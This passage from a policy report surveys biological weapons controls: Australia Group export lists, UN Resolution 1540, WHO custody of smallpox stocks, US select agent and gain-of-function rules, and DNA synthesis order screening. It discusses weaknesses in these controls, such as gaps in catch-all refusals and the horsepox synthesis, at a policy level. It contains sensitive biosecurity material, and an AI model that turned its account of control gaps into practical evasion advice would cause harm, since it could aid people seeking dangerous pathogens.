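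The group added biology in the early 1990s, after evidence that weapons programmes were buying biological goods in the same way. Western companies had supplied Iraq's programme, and in 1986 an American collection that distributes microbes to researchers had legally sent anthrax bacteria to the University of Baghdad. In December 1992 the group, by then 22 countries, agreed to control exports of 53 human and animal pathogens, ten toxins and seven types of equipment, according to Harris's *Dual-Use Threats*, a survey of biological controls.

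### What the lists cover

The Australia Group keeps two chemical lists and three biological ones. The biological lists cover human and animal pathogens and toxins, plant pathogens, and equipment. By March 2026 its *List of Human and Animal Pathogens and Toxins for Export Control* (2026) had 57 entries for viruses, 22 for bacteria, two for fungi and 22 for toxins. One entry can cover a whole family of organisms, such as the ebolaviruses. The list includes the smallpox virus, the anthrax bacterium, and pathogens that cause livestock diseases such as foot-and-mouth.

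The Australia Group's controls apply to a listed organism whether it came from a sick cow or was built from DNA in a laboratory. They also cover genes. Exporting any gene specific to a listed virus requires a licence, while exporting a gene from a listed bacterium or fungus requires one only if the gene is a significant hazard itself or could make another organism more dangerous. Licensed vaccines and packaged botulinum medicines are exempt.

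The Australia Group's *Control List of Dual-Use Biological Equipment and Related Technology and Software* (2025) has eleven categories, including high-containment laboratories, fermenters that hold 20 litres or more, chambers for exposing animals to airborne microbes, and machines that make DNA. The size limits are meant to separate equipment for producing microbes in quantity from ordinary teaching equipment. Since a buyer could order several small fermenters instead, the group asks manufacturers to watch for such orders.

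The controls cover know-how, whether shared by email or taught in a training course, but they exempt published information and basic scientific research. Most of what biologists learn from one another therefore falls outside them. The biological lists also omit growth medium, although Iraq's purchases of it helped to expose its biological weapons programme.

Members have revised the lists often in recent years:

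- In 2021 they added software that designs working genetic sequences for DNA-making machines to build.
- In 2022 they added four marine toxins and removed cholera toxin.
- They later added large machines for making peptides, which are short chains of the building blocks of proteins. They also added neosaxitoxin, a nerve poison closely related to one already on the list, as the US Bureau of Industry and Security (2024), which licenses dual-use exports, explained.
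- In March 2026 they removed lymphocytic choriomeningitis virus, which mice commonly carry.

The biggest change may be to DNA-making machines. The Australia Group's 2022 version of the equipment list covered only machines that could make stretches of more than 1,500 letters with few errors. By October 2025 the threshold had dropped to 500 letters, with no condition about errors. The lists can keep up with technology this way, but only by covering more of the machines that ordinary researchers use.

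### A fermenter for a foreign university

Suppose a university in a country outside the group orders a 50-litre fermenter from a manufacturer in a member country, and says it wants to produce enzymes for research. Because the machine is over the 20-litre limit, the manufacturer applies to its own government for a licence, and no international body takes part in the decision.

Under the Australia Group's *Guidelines for Transfers of Sensitive Chemical or Biological Items* (2015), the officials should consider whether a machine of that size suits the stated work and whether the university can keep it secure. They should also consider any dealer involved in the sale, what is known about the country's biological activities, how well the country controls its own exports, and whether terrorists could get hold of the machine.

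The officials then check whether another member has already refused to sell the university a similar fermenter. If so, they must consult that member before approving the sale. The nuclear suppliers follow the same "no undercut" rule. The member that refused cannot veto the sale, and the duty to consult ends if its refusal expires or is withdrawn.

The remaining concern is that the university might resell the machine abroad. The officials may be satisfied that it does not intend to re-export the machine, or that its government would control a re-export under the same guidelines. If not, they should obtain an assurance that the university will seek their consent before re-exporting it.

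Under the guidelines, the government should refuse the licence if it judges that the fermenter is intended for a weapons programme or for terrorism, or that there is a significant risk of diversion. Otherwise it grants the licence, which also covers the instructions the university needs to install, run and repair the machine. Some governments, including the US government, check on a few buyers after delivery, but the guidelines do not require it.

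If the university orders a sample of anthrax bacteria, the officials ask much the same questions, but they can't learn anything from the size of the order. The list sets no minimum quantity for live cultures, because one vial is enough to grow any amount.

A 15-litre fermenter is not on the list, so the manufacturer can normally ship it without a licence. Under the catch-all rule, however, the sale needs a licence if the government warns the manufacturer that the machine may be meant for a weapons programme. A manufacturer that already knows of such a purpose must tell the government, which decides whether to require a licence. The rule lets officials act on intelligence about a buyer without waiting for the group to amend a list, and it could apply to growth medium too. But the no-undercut rule does not cover catch-all refusals. Members are only encouraged to tell one another about these,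 so a manufacturer in another member country could lawfully fill the order.

### Resolution 1540

The Australia Group's rules apply only in countries that choose to follow them, but UN Security Council Resolution 1540 binds every country. The Council adopted it unanimously in April 2004, after the exposure of the Khan network. It requires governments to control exports and to pass and enforce laws that keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons from terrorists and other private groups.

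The resolution contains no control list. According to *The Australia Group at 40* (Brockmann, 2025), most countries that have since introduced export controls have taken their control lists from the Australia Group, either directly or through the European Union's list. The group has 42 member countries, and its lists are now the basis for much of the world's law on the subject.

Compliance is hard to measure and appears to be weakest for biology. By December 2014, 173 countries had reported to the UN committee that oversees the resolution, but Harris notes that most of the measures they described concerned nuclear or chemical items. The reports also list only formal measures. Brockmann, who has worked on training programmes for export officials, found that some governments think laboratory safety rules and controls on a few viruses and toxins are enough to meet their obligations.

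The resolution is also aimed at private groups, so a government could enforce strict export controls and satisfy the committee while running a secret weapons programme.

### Members, outsiders and controls outside the group

Only Mexico, in 2013, and India, in 2018, have joined the Australia Group since 2007. An applicant must belong to both the BWC and the treaty banning chemical weapons, make or trade in the controlled goods, enforce the guidelines, and have the approval of every existing member. Countries that cannot or do not want to join may still declare that they will follow the guidelines. Kazakhstan did so in 2015, and Albania and Montenegro in 2025, according to the Australia Group (2026).

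Neither Russia nor China is a member of the Australia Group. Their absence makes agreement easier, and Brockmann judges that the group has found consensus on changes to its lists more consistently than the other export control bodies. Their absence also explains how India could join, although China has kept India out of the Nuclear Suppliers Group. But the group's rules do not bind two countries with large biological industries.

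In 2002 China began requiring licences for exports of listed pathogens, toxins and equipment, using a list much like the Australia Group's. Foreign buyers had to promise not to use the goods for biological weapons or pass them on without Chinese consent. In December 2024 China merged these rules into a single regulation on dual-use goods. Chinese officials ask buyers for assurances similar to those group members require, but they take no part in the group's exchange of information about refused exports. They may therefore not know that a member has already refused a buyer who applies to a Chinese manufacturer.

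The United States has gone beyond the group's lists. On 16 January 2025 it began controlling exports of advanced flow cytometers, which measure many features of individual cells at high speed, and of a type of mass spectrometer designed for large-scale protein studies. Neither instrument is used to grow pathogens, but the Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) was concerned about the large biological datasets they produce, and wrote that certain countries were trying to exploit such techniques for "asymmetric military advantage". FDD (2025) described the rule as targeting China's biotechnology sector and connected it with the use of such data to train AI systems.

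Under the Australia Group's controls on fermenters, member governments consider whether a particular buyer might make a weapon. The American instruments rule is also meant to limit a rival's general progress in a field with mostly medical uses. The United States may have good reasons for that, but the rule makes it harder to believe the group's older claim that export controls leave peaceful science alone.

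### Do the controls breach Article X of the BWC?

The Australia Group is the main target of developing countries' complaint that export controls conflict with Article X of the BWC. Critics object to a self-selected group judging which members of the same treaty may buy a fermenter. A university that fails to get one has no international body to appeal to. India used to be among the critics, and an article in the Indian journal CBW Magazine (2008) complained that the group had "always searched for legitimacy". India joined in 2018, which suggests that part of its objection was to being left out.

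Like exporters in the protocol talks, the members answer that Article III of the BWC obliges them to ask what a buyer intends. The Australia Group's *Objectives of the Group* presents licensing as a way to carry out Articles I and III. Members add that suppliers sell more freely when they trust the buyer. They have also offered to help other countries write export laws, as a form of Article X cooperation.

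The Australia Group's guidelines protect less trade than they appear to. They are not meant to impede trade that "could not contribute" to weapons or terrorism, but almost any dual-use item could contribute, which is why it is on a list. Article X of the BWC protects exchange for peaceful purposes, a much wider category. The members have a stronger argument when they cite Article III and point out that they judge each sale separately.

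It therefore matters how much trade the controls block, but the evidence is poor. Exporting governments say they refuse very few applications for most destinations. The group keeps refusals confidential and publishes no totals, so outsiders cannot check this claim or see whether a few countries account for most refusals. Even a complete count would miss buyers who never apply because they expect a refusal, and firms that turn down orders to avoid the paperwork.

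China has taken the complaint to the UN General Assembly, which adopted resolutions on the "peaceful uses" of technology in 2021, 2022 and 2024. Many countries understood them as criticism of all the export control groups. Every Australia Group country voted against them or abstained, and India abstained each time. Kazakhstan, which had promised to follow the group's guidelines, voted for all three, which suggests that a government can find the controls useful at home and still resent the way a few countries write them. In the BWC talks of August 2026, the chairman asked Australia, Cuba and the Netherlands to look for wording on transfers that both sides could accept, according to CBW Events.

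### How the group differs from the nuclear suppliers

The Australia Group and the Nuclear Suppliers Group are similar in design. Both are informal and decide by consensus, national governments make the licensing decisions, and members tell each other when they deny a licence.

| | Nuclear Suppliers Group | Australia Group |
|---|---|---|
| Members | 48 countries, including Russia and China | 42 countries and the EU, without Russia or China |
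| Main condition of sale | For trigger-list items, IAEA inspection of all the buyer's nuclear material | Assurances about use and resale |
| Who can supply | Fewer than ten countries sell reactors or enrichment and reprocessing technology | Manufacturers and culture collections in many countries |
| Civilian users | Mainly power companies and research institutes | Hospitals, universities, farms' veterinary laboratories, drug companies and breweries |

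The figure for nuclear suppliers comes from Harris's *Concluding Observations*, a comparison of the two technologies with computing.

The most important difference between nuclear and biological export controls is inspection. The Australia Group's lists all work like the nuclear suppliers' dual-use list, under which officials judge each sale separately. The group has no equivalent of the nuclear trigger list because no international agency could inspect the buyer, even if members agreed to require full inspections.

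Suppliers of biological items also lose their influence sooner than nuclear suppliers. The owner of a nuclear power station depends on its suppliers for decades, but a laboratory that receives a live culture can grow its own supply. A supplier that later has doubts can then withhold only spare parts for the equipment.

Refusing an export also achieves less. Harris points out that a skilled person can obtain most dangerous pathogens from infected animals or soil, and that machines for making DNA are now widely available. The Pentagon's germ plant in Nevada showed how much can be done with ordinary commercial equipment. Export controls probably delay a government most when it needs specialised equipment or an organism that is hard to find in the wild.

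## Locking up pathogens: smallpox virus and the US select agent rules

Export controls apply to a pathogen only when somebody sends it abroad. For laboratories that hold dangerous organisms, governments have borrowed more directly from the control of nuclear material, which inspectors track with accounts, seals and cameras. Governments decide who may hold an organism, record where it is and keep everyone else out. Most countries follow such rules for smallpox virus, and the United States applies its own to several dozen other pathogens and toxins.

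### Two declared stocks of smallpox virus

Smallpox virus is the pathogen best suited to control by custody. It infects only people, whereas anthrax bacteria survive in soil and livestock, so no government could hope to hold all of them. The last natural outbreak of smallpox ended in Somalia in 1977, and since then the virus has existed, as far as anybody knows, only in laboratories. Smallpox killed an estimated 300 million people in the 20th century, and a new outbreak could be devastating because countries have stopped vaccinating against it, according to Asher (2026), in *6 forgotten smallpox samples have been found in a US lab*.

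The last person to die of smallpox was Janet Parker, a medical photographer at the University of Birmingham in Britain, who worked in the same building as a laboratory that studied the virus. She caught it in 1978, a year after the last natural case. The World Health Organization (WHO) was already asking laboratories to destroy their samples or hand them to an approved centre, and her death that year made it harder for them to refuse. Dozens of laboratories held the virus in the 1970s, but by 1984 only two declared stocks remained, at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) in Atlanta and at an institute in Moscow. Russia moved its stock in 1994 to Vector, a research centre in Siberia.

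WHO teams inspect both sites, normally every two years, to check that the virus is safely contained. Since 1999 an international WHO committee of scientists has reviewed proposals for research with the live virus and reported to the World Health Assembly, the yearly meeting of WHO's member countries. WHO also bars any other laboratory from holding more than a fifth of the virus's genome, and a laboratory that receives a piece of the DNA may not pass it on.

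WHO's controls on smallpox virus are weaker than the IAEA's nuclear controls. They rest on resolutions and recommendations, not a treaty, and WHO cannot punish a country that ignores them. Its inspectors concentrate on safety.

The arrangement resembles the NPT more than the BWC, since two countries keep stocks of the smallpox virus that all the others have given up, on the understanding that they will eventually destroy them. In 1996 the World Health Assembly set 30 June 1999 as the date for destroying the stocks. In May 1999 it postponed destruction until 2002 at the latest, and in 2002 it dropped the deadline. The Assembly has since reaffirmed that the stocks should be destroyed, but it has not set a new date. In 2011 the United States and Russia wanted to postpone the question for five years, and Iran led the countries that objected.

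Supporters of keeping the virus want to study how it evolved and how it interacts with the immune system. Drug developers have also tested antiviral medicines against it. Opponents answer that scientists already have the full genome sequence, and that manufacturers can make the vaccine without smallpox virus. According to Asher, a review commissioned by WHO in 2010 concluded that the stocks served no essential public health purpose.

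The two governments also argue that other samples may exist. In 2014 staff found six forgotten vials of freeze-dried virus, dating from the 1950s, in a government laboratory in Maryland. They had been there the whole time the United States was one of two official custodians. A vial in a cold room produces none of the signs that help inspectors find uranium enrichment, such as heavy electricity use or stray particles.

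The custodians are another weakness. Alibek, the former deputy director of Biopreparat, the Soviet organisation whose institutes included Vector, said that the Soviet Union produced smallpox virus in bulk for weapons during the 1980s. If he was right, WHO had entrusted one of the two declared stocks to a government that was secretly making weapons from the same virus. Inspections of the declared stock could not have revealed this, just as the IAEA's checks on Iraq's declared uranium missed the rest of its programme.

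### What the horsepox synthesis implied

In 2017 it became public that David Evans, a virologist at the University of Alberta in Canada, had led a small team that built horsepox virus from DNA made to order by a commercial company. Horsepox, a relative of smallpox, is not known to cause serious disease in people and may have died out in nature. The team, funded by an American drug company, wanted to develop the virus as a vaccine and published the work in 2018.

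Earlier teams had rebuilt polio virus and the 1918 influenza virus, but pox viruses are far larger, and some specialists had regarded their size as a protection. The horsepox work implied that a skilled enough laboratory might one day recreate smallpox virus without access to the stocks in Atlanta or Siberia. Guarding those stocks would then no longer be enough to control access to the virus.

The synthesis weakened both sides of the dispute over destroying the stocks. Destruction would be less final, and keeping the stocks became less valuable, since scientists who needed the live virus in an emergency could perhaps make it. There is still a safety case for destruction, because the stocks could no longer leak or be stolen.

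Many biosecurity specialists thought that Evans's team should not have done the work, or at least should not have published it. They argued that safer smallpox vaccines already existed, so the gain was small, and that the paper could help someone with bad intentions. Evans replied that the world had to accept that such synthesis was possible and plan for it. The team had broken no rules, because WHO's limits applied to smallpox virus DNA and horsepox was not on the lists of dangerous agents.

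Locks on the two stocks still keep smallpox virus from anyone who lacks the skill to build it, which is nearly everybody. To stop the few who have that skill, governments must rely on the law and on the companies that make DNA. Synthesising smallpox virus without government authority has been a crime in the United States since 2004. The law deters people who fear being caught, but somebody has to notice the attempt, and the company that receives the DNA order is the most likely to do so.

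### From mail-order plague to the select agent rules

American controls on other pathogens began with a 1995 case. Larry Wayne Harris, a licensed microbiologist in Ohio with neo-Nazi sympathies, ordered three vials of freeze-dried plague bacteria by mail from the American Type Culture Collection, a major supplier of microbes. He used a forged letterhead and the identification number of the laboratory where he worked. The supplier became suspicious because he telephoned so often about his order. Prosecutors could convict him only of mail fraud for the letterhead, because no American law stopped a private citizen from ordering plague bacteria for personal use (Tucker 2007, *Strategies to Prevent Bioterrorism*).

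Congress responded in 1996 with a law that required health officials to list the organisms and toxins most useful to terrorists, which became known as select agents. From 1997 anyone who shipped or received a select agent had to register with the CDC and report each transaction. The rule closed the gap that the plague order had exposed but left a larger one, because laboratories that only kept select agents did not have to register.

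The anthrax letters exposed this gap in the autumn of 2001. The letters, two of which were addressed to senators, infected 22 people and killed five. Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) officials admitted to the Senate that they could not identify all the American laboratories that held anthrax bacteria. After a nuclear theft, investigators would at least have had a list of the places that held the material.

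The USA Patriot Act, which Congress passed within weeks, made it a crime to possess a biological agent without a peaceful justification. It also barred several groups from handling select agents, including people with felony convictions, people with certain histories of mental illness or illegal drug use, and citizens of countries that the State Department lists as sponsors of terrorism. The Bioterrorism Act of June 2002 then required every laboratory that possessed, used or transferred select agents to register and improve its security. It also required FBI checks for scientists who wanted to work with the agents. Hospital laboratories were exempt if they destroyed a patient's sample within a set time.

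The new rules were expensive to follow, and breaking them could lead to prosecution. Louisiana State University spent about $130,000 on security systems for its laboratories. In 2003 the FBI arrested Thomas Butler, a plague researcher at Texas Tech University, in connection with 30 missing vials of bacteria. A jury acquitted him of failing to report them but convicted him on 47 other counts, mostly fraud. By October 2006, Tucker reports, 335 American organisations had registered to work with human select agents and another 75 with agents that threaten animals and crops.

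Germany has never had a serious bioterrorist attack and built its controls around safety. A 1900 law already required scientists to have certain qualifications and a licence before working with dangerous pathogens. Today German rules sort all known microbes into four risk groups, so they cover far more organisms than the American list. Some scientists must also pass a reliability check, much like the one for access to state secrets, that can take extremist views into account. Unlike the United States, Germany does not refuse access because of nationality. The German system fits the biology better, since a microbe's danger does not depend on whether a terrorist has shown interest in it. However, the system leaves enforcement to many agencies.

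### How registration and vetting work now

Two agencies run the American programme, the CDC for human pathogens and the Department of Agriculture for those of animals and plants. The select agent list has more than 60 entries. The agencies must review it every two years, and in 2025 they removed some bacteria that cause brucellosis, a livestock disease that people can also catch.

A university that wants to study plague bacteria must first appoint an official responsible for compliance. It must also tell the CDC which agents it will hold, in which rooms, and who will work there, and submit plans for security, safety and emergencies. Government inspectors visit before the CDC grants a registration, which lasts up to three years, and they can return at short notice.

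Each researcher gives fingerprints and personal details to the FBI, which searches criminal, immigration and terrorism records for anything that legally disqualifies the person. Approval lasts at most three years. The university must log who enters the rooms, keep an inventory of stored samples, get permission before sending a sample elsewhere and report any theft, loss or release immediately.

Since 2013, stricter rules have applied to the agents judged most dangerous, including the anthrax bacterium, Ebola virus and smallpox virus. Laboratories must assess whether people are trustworthy before giving them access to these agents, and must keep assessing them afterwards. Colleagues must report worrying behaviour. The FBI checks only records, so these assessments and reports are the part of the system that might reveal that a scientist with a clean past is becoming dangerous.

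The programme lets laboratories hold small amounts of a listed toxin without registering, under thresholds rather like the IAEA's significant quantities. It sets no such threshold for bacteria and viruses, because they multiply. Harris calls inventory controls on them problematic for the same reason. An inventory can reveal that a vial is missing, but not that a scientist has copied a strain and left the original in place.

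### The objection to "nuclearization"

Franz, Ehrlich and colleagues, five members of the government's advisory board on biosecurity, attacked the whole approach in 2009 in *The "Nuclearization" of Biology Is a Threat to Health and Security*. They dated the first use of the "nuclear model" in biology to the 1997 registration rule. They wrote while national committees were debating tighter screening of scientists, and urged researchers to join the debate before it was too late.

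Franz and colleagues began with Chyba's contrast between bomb material, which governments can guard, and pathogens, which are already widespread. They added that the tools of genetic engineering had reached secondary schools and private homes, and they considered the spread of biotechnology "essentially complete". On that view, it was too late to try to keep the technology in a few hands.

They also thought the rules targeted the wrong people. Legislators were watching the scientists who worked with a short list of microbes, hoping to stop perhaps one dangerous person in ten million. Researchers in immunology or synthetic biology, whose work might be just as open to misuse, faced little of this scrutiny.

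Finally, they warned that the rules could leave the country less safe. The rules made it harder to do the research that produces vaccines and medicines, which are the main defence against both natural epidemics and attacks. A government can over-regulate without noticing, because nobody can count the discoveries lost when researchers move to easier subjects.

Tucker had already collected some examples. Microbiologists at Stanford University stopped working with select agents because the paperwork and security outweighed the scientific value of keeping them. Other institutions destroyed strain collections built up over many years. Meanwhile, a large rise in biological defence spending drew in scientists with little experience of dangerous pathogens, which created new accident risks.

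The best attempt to measure the effect is *Effects of the USA PATRIOT Act and the 2002 Bioterrorism Preparedness Act on select agent research in the United States* (Dias et al., 2010). It compares published research on the anthrax bacterium and the Ebola virus before and after the laws, with *Klebsiella pneumoniae*, a bacterium that is not a select agent, as a control. If the rules had driven scientists away, the number of papers and authors should have fallen.

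Research on both organisms grew after 2002. More researchers published, more institutions took part, and the work did not concentrate in a few laboratories. But the study found two kinds of damage. Scientists moved in and out of select agent research faster than before, which did not happen with *Klebsiella*. Each million dollars of American research money also produced far fewer papers, so the cost per paper rose between two and five times.

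The second result supports the critics less than it appears to, because federal spending on these organisms soared after the anthrax letters, and papers per dollar would probably have fallen in any field whose budget grew so fast. Some of the money went to buildings and equipment that led to papers only later, or to vaccine development, which led to few. The rules surely added to costs, but the study cannot separate their effect from that of the spending boom. The first result counts against the strongest form of the warning, since the field did not shrink. It might have grown faster without the rules, but Franz and colleagues said nobody could estimate that loss.

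The anthrax letters give defenders of the rules a strong reply. In August 2008 the Justice Department named the sender as Bruce Ivins, a microbiologist who worked on anthrax vaccines at the US Army's infectious disease institute at Fort Detrick, Maryland. Ivins had killed himself days earlier, as prosecutors were preparing to charge him, so the case never went to trial. A National Academies committee concluded in 2011 that the genetic evidence was consistent with the spores having come from a flask in his care but did not prove it on its own.

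If the Justice Department was right, the worst biological attack in American history came from inside a government laboratory. The attacker did not need to dig bacteria out of the soil or build them from DNA, although both were possible in principle. It then makes sense to watch the people who already have the best strains and the most skill, even if this does nothing about everybody else. Franz, who had once commanded the institute where Ivins worked, mentions the suicide in the editorial but still presents the insider as one person in ten million. The relevant group is the few thousand people with access to select agents, and the odds look higher among them.

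It is less clear that the rules would have stopped Ivins. He had lawful access to anthrax bacteria for years, before and after the 2002 law, and an FBI search for criminal convictions would not have excluded him. In 2011 a panel of psychiatrists and other experts concluded that his medical records contained enough to bar him from such work, had his employers looked at them. The behavioural checks that became compulsory in 2013 address this failure, but they depend on colleagues and supervisors, and his had known him for decades. Nuclear plants also have to guard against theft by trusted employees, but a thief there has to carry kilograms of metal or powder past radiation detectors, whereas a biologist could remove an invisible amount of a living culture.

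### A pathogens research authority

The select agent rules apply only in the United States. In April 2006, according to Tucker, only 48 countries had laws requiring laboratories or scientists to be licensed or registered for work with dangerous organisms. The US rules control who holds a listed microbe but do much less to regulate experiments that might produce a more dangerous one.

In 2001 Australian scientists trying to develop a contraceptive for wild mice reported that they had accidentally made mousepox, which does not infect people, lethal even to vaccinated mice. Critics worried that somebody might try the same with smallpox. Mousepox was on no list of weapons agents and the scientists had no hostile purpose, so security rules based on locks and background checks would have given no reason for concern.

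John Steinbruner and Elisa Harris, arms control specialists at the University of Maryland, proposed a different system in their article *Controlling Dangerous Pathogens* (2003), which they and their colleagues later developed into a detailed plan. Scientists and laboratories doing the most sensitive work would need a licence, and independent experts would review each project before it started. The level of review would depend on how much harm the results could do:

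- A local committee would review work of potential concern, such as changes that might make an ordinary microbe more dangerous.
- A national authority would review work of moderate concern, mostly on organisms already recognised as weapons agents.
- An international pathogens research authority would review the small number of projects of extreme concern, such as work with an eradicated virus.

The international authority would also set the standards for the other two levels. The rules would bind government, university and company laboratories, but the plan would affect only a tiny share of biological research. WHO's smallpox committee already did something similar for one virus.

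In one respect, Steinbruner and Harris's plan was a better nuclear analogy than the select agent list. It borrowed an international body with legal authority and a duty on countries to open certain activities to outside judgement, rather than trying to count microbes. Like the IAEA, it also needed governments to cooperate, and this was its main difficulty. The United States had rejected the BWC protocol only two years earlier, and an authority that could forbid experiments would have been more intrusive than short visits by inspectors.

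Many scientists preferred to regulate themselves. In 2004 a National Academies committee chaired by the geneticist Gerald Fink recommended that local biosafety committees, which already reviewed genetic engineering, also look for experiments of concern and that a national board advise them. The US government largely followed this recommendation. Supporters of this approach argued that researchers understand the risks best and would resent an outside licensing body. The weakness is that local committee members are colleagues of the researchers they review, and their institution wants the grant.

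The plan also faced practical objections. A file of proposals for the world's most dangerous experiments would attract spies and terrorists. International review could delay urgent work during an epidemic. The mousepox team did not expect its result, so it might not have asked for permission, though a rule requiring scientists to stop and report unexpected results would help. A government with a secret weapons programme would never submit its projects. This last objection applies to most biological controls and is not decisive here, since the plan was meant to make open research safer and secrecy more suspicious. No government has offered to negotiate the authority.

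### American rules on dangerous research in 2026

The United States has since moved towards national control of risky experiments through research funding rather than licences, mainly at the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the world's largest public funder of biomedical research. A policy due to take effect on 6 May 2025 would have required universities and funding agencies to review far more organisms and types of experiment than before, according to COGR, an association of American research universities. On 5 May, President Trump replaced it with an executive order on "dangerous gain-of-function research", meaning experiments that make a pathogen more harmful or more transmissible. Within two days NIH stopped accepting new applications for such work, as it announced in *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research*.

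The US government issued the permanent rules in July 2026. *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) bans federal funding for research that seeks, achieves or runs a substantial risk of achieving any of seven outcomes, if the result could cause serious harm to society. The outcomes include making a pathogen more harmful or easier to spread, helping it resist vaccines or drugs, changing the species it can infect, and recreating an eradicated or extinct agent. A team probably could not use federal money to repeat the reconstruction of the 1918 influenza virus.

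| Type of research | Federal funding |
|---|---|
| Dangerous gain-of-function research | Banned |
| Research that might turn out to be dangerous gain-of-function research | Allowed if an independent review body finds that it is not |
| Research in "countries of concern", or abroad with institutions or people of concern | Banned |
| Other research that could threaten the public, in countries with weak oversight | Allowed only after an assessment of the risk and of the institution's safeguards |

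The seven outcomes resemble those that earlier American policies singled out. The Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* made this point about the similar list in the executive order. The biggest change is that the government now refuses to pay for such work, which it used to review. It has also dropped the list of pathogens that decided which projects needed review. The new policy can apply to any organism that causes harm, so it would cover a case like mousepox if the effects could be serious enough. The BWC likewise bans agents by purpose without naming them.

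Scientists must assess their own projects and declare in writing whether the policy covers each one. A committee of at least five people at the university then weighs the risks of any doubtful project and sends its plan to the funding agency, which passes it to a single national review body. That body should answer within 90 days and may audit up to a quarter of the declarations that a project raises no concern. If an experiment unexpectedly produces a forbidden outcome, the scientists must stop and report it within 24 hours. Scientists or institutions that break the rules can lose all federal funding for biology for up to five years.

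The policy applies mainly to institutions that receive federal money. A university with federal grants must check all its biological research, including privately funded projects, and report risky projects every year. A company that takes no federal money is only "strongly encouraged" to do the same. The policy states that stopping the work nationwide would require a new law. In most cases, it also does not cover purely computational research, even the design of new biological agents, until someone proposes to make them.

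The select agent rules still apply unchanged alongside it. A scientist working with plague bacteria may therefore need FBI approval to enter the laboratory and a separate decision on whether the experiment can receive federal money.

Microbiologists objected quickly. The American Society for Microbiology (ASM) said the banned categories were so broad that the policy would weaken the country's response to outbreaks, according to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down 'dangerous' gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*. Some of the criticism came from people who had wanted stricter rules. The epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, a long-standing critic of risky pathogen experiments, thought the text left so much uncertain that the policy could turn out too lax or too strict. The biosecurity specialist Gigi Gronvall expected it to discourage infectious disease research. Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议*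 (2026), a Chinese account, reports both views.

The same article describes 40 projects that the government had suspended in 2025. About half concerned tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and which doctors can usually treat, and some others involved antibodies. Neither is a likely source of the next pandemic. The suspensions suggest that the 2009 fear of over-regulation was reasonable, and that a rule based on possible consequences can restrict too much research when officials apply it cautiously. A list of pathogens is crude, but scientists can check whether an organism is on it.

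The policy tells agencies to publish guidance within 120 days in one passage and within 180 days in another, so the deadline is either 17 November 2026 or 16 January 2027. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) keeps existing project suspensions in force until NIH sets its own requirements.

Two further changes are under discussion. A draft from NIH (2026) would extend its safety rules, which now cover genetic engineering, to all biological hazards, while easing the burden on low-risk research. The public could comment until 19 October. In the Senate, the *Risky Research Review Act* (2025) would create a Life Sciences Research Security Board. The board would come closer to the national authority that Steinbruner and Harris described, although it would control federal funding rather than license laboratories. Neither measure would create an international level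 of review. For research abroad, the United States relies on withholding its own money, which has no effect on a laboratory that another government pays for.

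## Checks on DNA orders and on access to biological AI tools

David Evans's team bought the DNA for its horsepox virus from a commercial company, so the sale is an obvious place for a check. George Church, a geneticist at Harvard University, had called for such checks in his 2004 paper "A synthetic biohazard non-proliferation proposal". McCullagh's *Will synthetic biology spawn biohackers?* (2004) reproduces a trade-press article from that June in which Church compared the possible misuse of synthetic biology with the nuclear danger.

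Church wanted governments to license and track DNA-making machines and the chemicals they use. The machines would block dangerous sequences. Companies that sell DNA would compare every order with the genomes of the select agents. A clearinghouse would examine the matches, look for related orders at other companies and alert the police. The plan also covered exemptions for approved researchers and ways to pay for the system, according to Epstein, Williams and Sharkey (2026), in *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies*.

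A licensed machine with tracked chemicals is a little like an enrichment plant under safeguards. Machines and chemicals can be tracked more reliably than microbes because they do not multiply. Tracking them does not stop someone from taking a pathogen from a freezer or a sick animal. Church did not want to slow the field down, and in a later essay, *Safeguarding Biology* (2009), he warned against reducing the precautionary principle to "First, do nothing".

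Companies began checking DNA orders early because it was more practical for laboratories to order large genes than to make them. Nouri and Chyba pointed out that a laboratory could easily buy a DNA synthesizer, but building a large gene with it would be slow and difficult, while a specialist company could deliver one within days or weeks. The United States did not require synthesizers to refuse jobs until November 2026, and companies still have no shared clearinghouse.

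### How a company checks an order

Suppose a university researcher orders a gene. The company checks that the customer is real, works where they claim to work and is not on a government list of banned buyers. Staff also look for warning signs, such as an odd delivery arrangement or a research purpose that does not fit the customer's job.

Software then compares the sequence with databases of known organisms, and the protein it would produce with known proteins. If the closest match is a listed pathogen or toxin, a human expert reviews the order and can accept it, refuse it or ask the customer for more information. A match alone is not grounds for refusal, because a customer such as a vaccine laboratory may have a good reason to order a gene from a dangerous virus. If doubts remain, American guidance advises the company to contact the FBI. Members of the main industry group keep their records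 for eight years, which is also how long American prosecutors have to charge someone with illegally possessing a biological agent.

Deciding which sequences are dangerous is hard because related organisms share many genes, and many of a pathogen's genes have ordinary functions that its harmless relatives also need. The American law against making smallpox virus covers any virus with more than 85% of the same gene sequence, which arguably includes the virus used in the smallpox vaccine. In 2010 a National Academies committee concluded that scientists could not yet predict from a sequence alone whether an organism would cause disease.

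Because nearly all customers are honest, even a low rate of false alarms can mean reviewing many harmless orders. Suppose a company receives 100,000 orders a year, one of them from a would-be attacker, and its software wrongly flags 1% of harmless orders. Its experts would have to review about 1,000 harmless orders to find the attacker's, assuming the software flagged that one too.

Falling DNA prices make expert review of orders harder to afford. Synthetic DNA cost more than $10 a letter in 2002, and the price has since fallen more than a thousandfold, according to *A system capable of verifiably and privately screening global DNA synthesis*. A gene of 1,000 letters that once cost over $10,000 now costs around $10, which pays for very little of an expert's time.

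The paper proposes automating the check. Its software, developed in a Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) project called SecureDNA, looks for short stretches of dangerous sequences and ignores any that also occur in harmless organisms. It encrypts both the order and the list of hazards, so customers' designs stay secret and nobody can use the list as a guide to what is dangerous. SecureDNA is free, as is a screening tool from the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), which grew out of a proposal by NTI and the World Economic Forum.

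Benchtop synthesizers, which make DNA in the buyer's own laboratory, are harder to control because no outside company sees the sequence. The manufacturer can check who buys the machine and can design it to run each job only after an outside screening service approves it. The laboratory then has to keep the machine connected, and someone has to track where it goes if the first owner sells it.

### Two decades of voluntary rules

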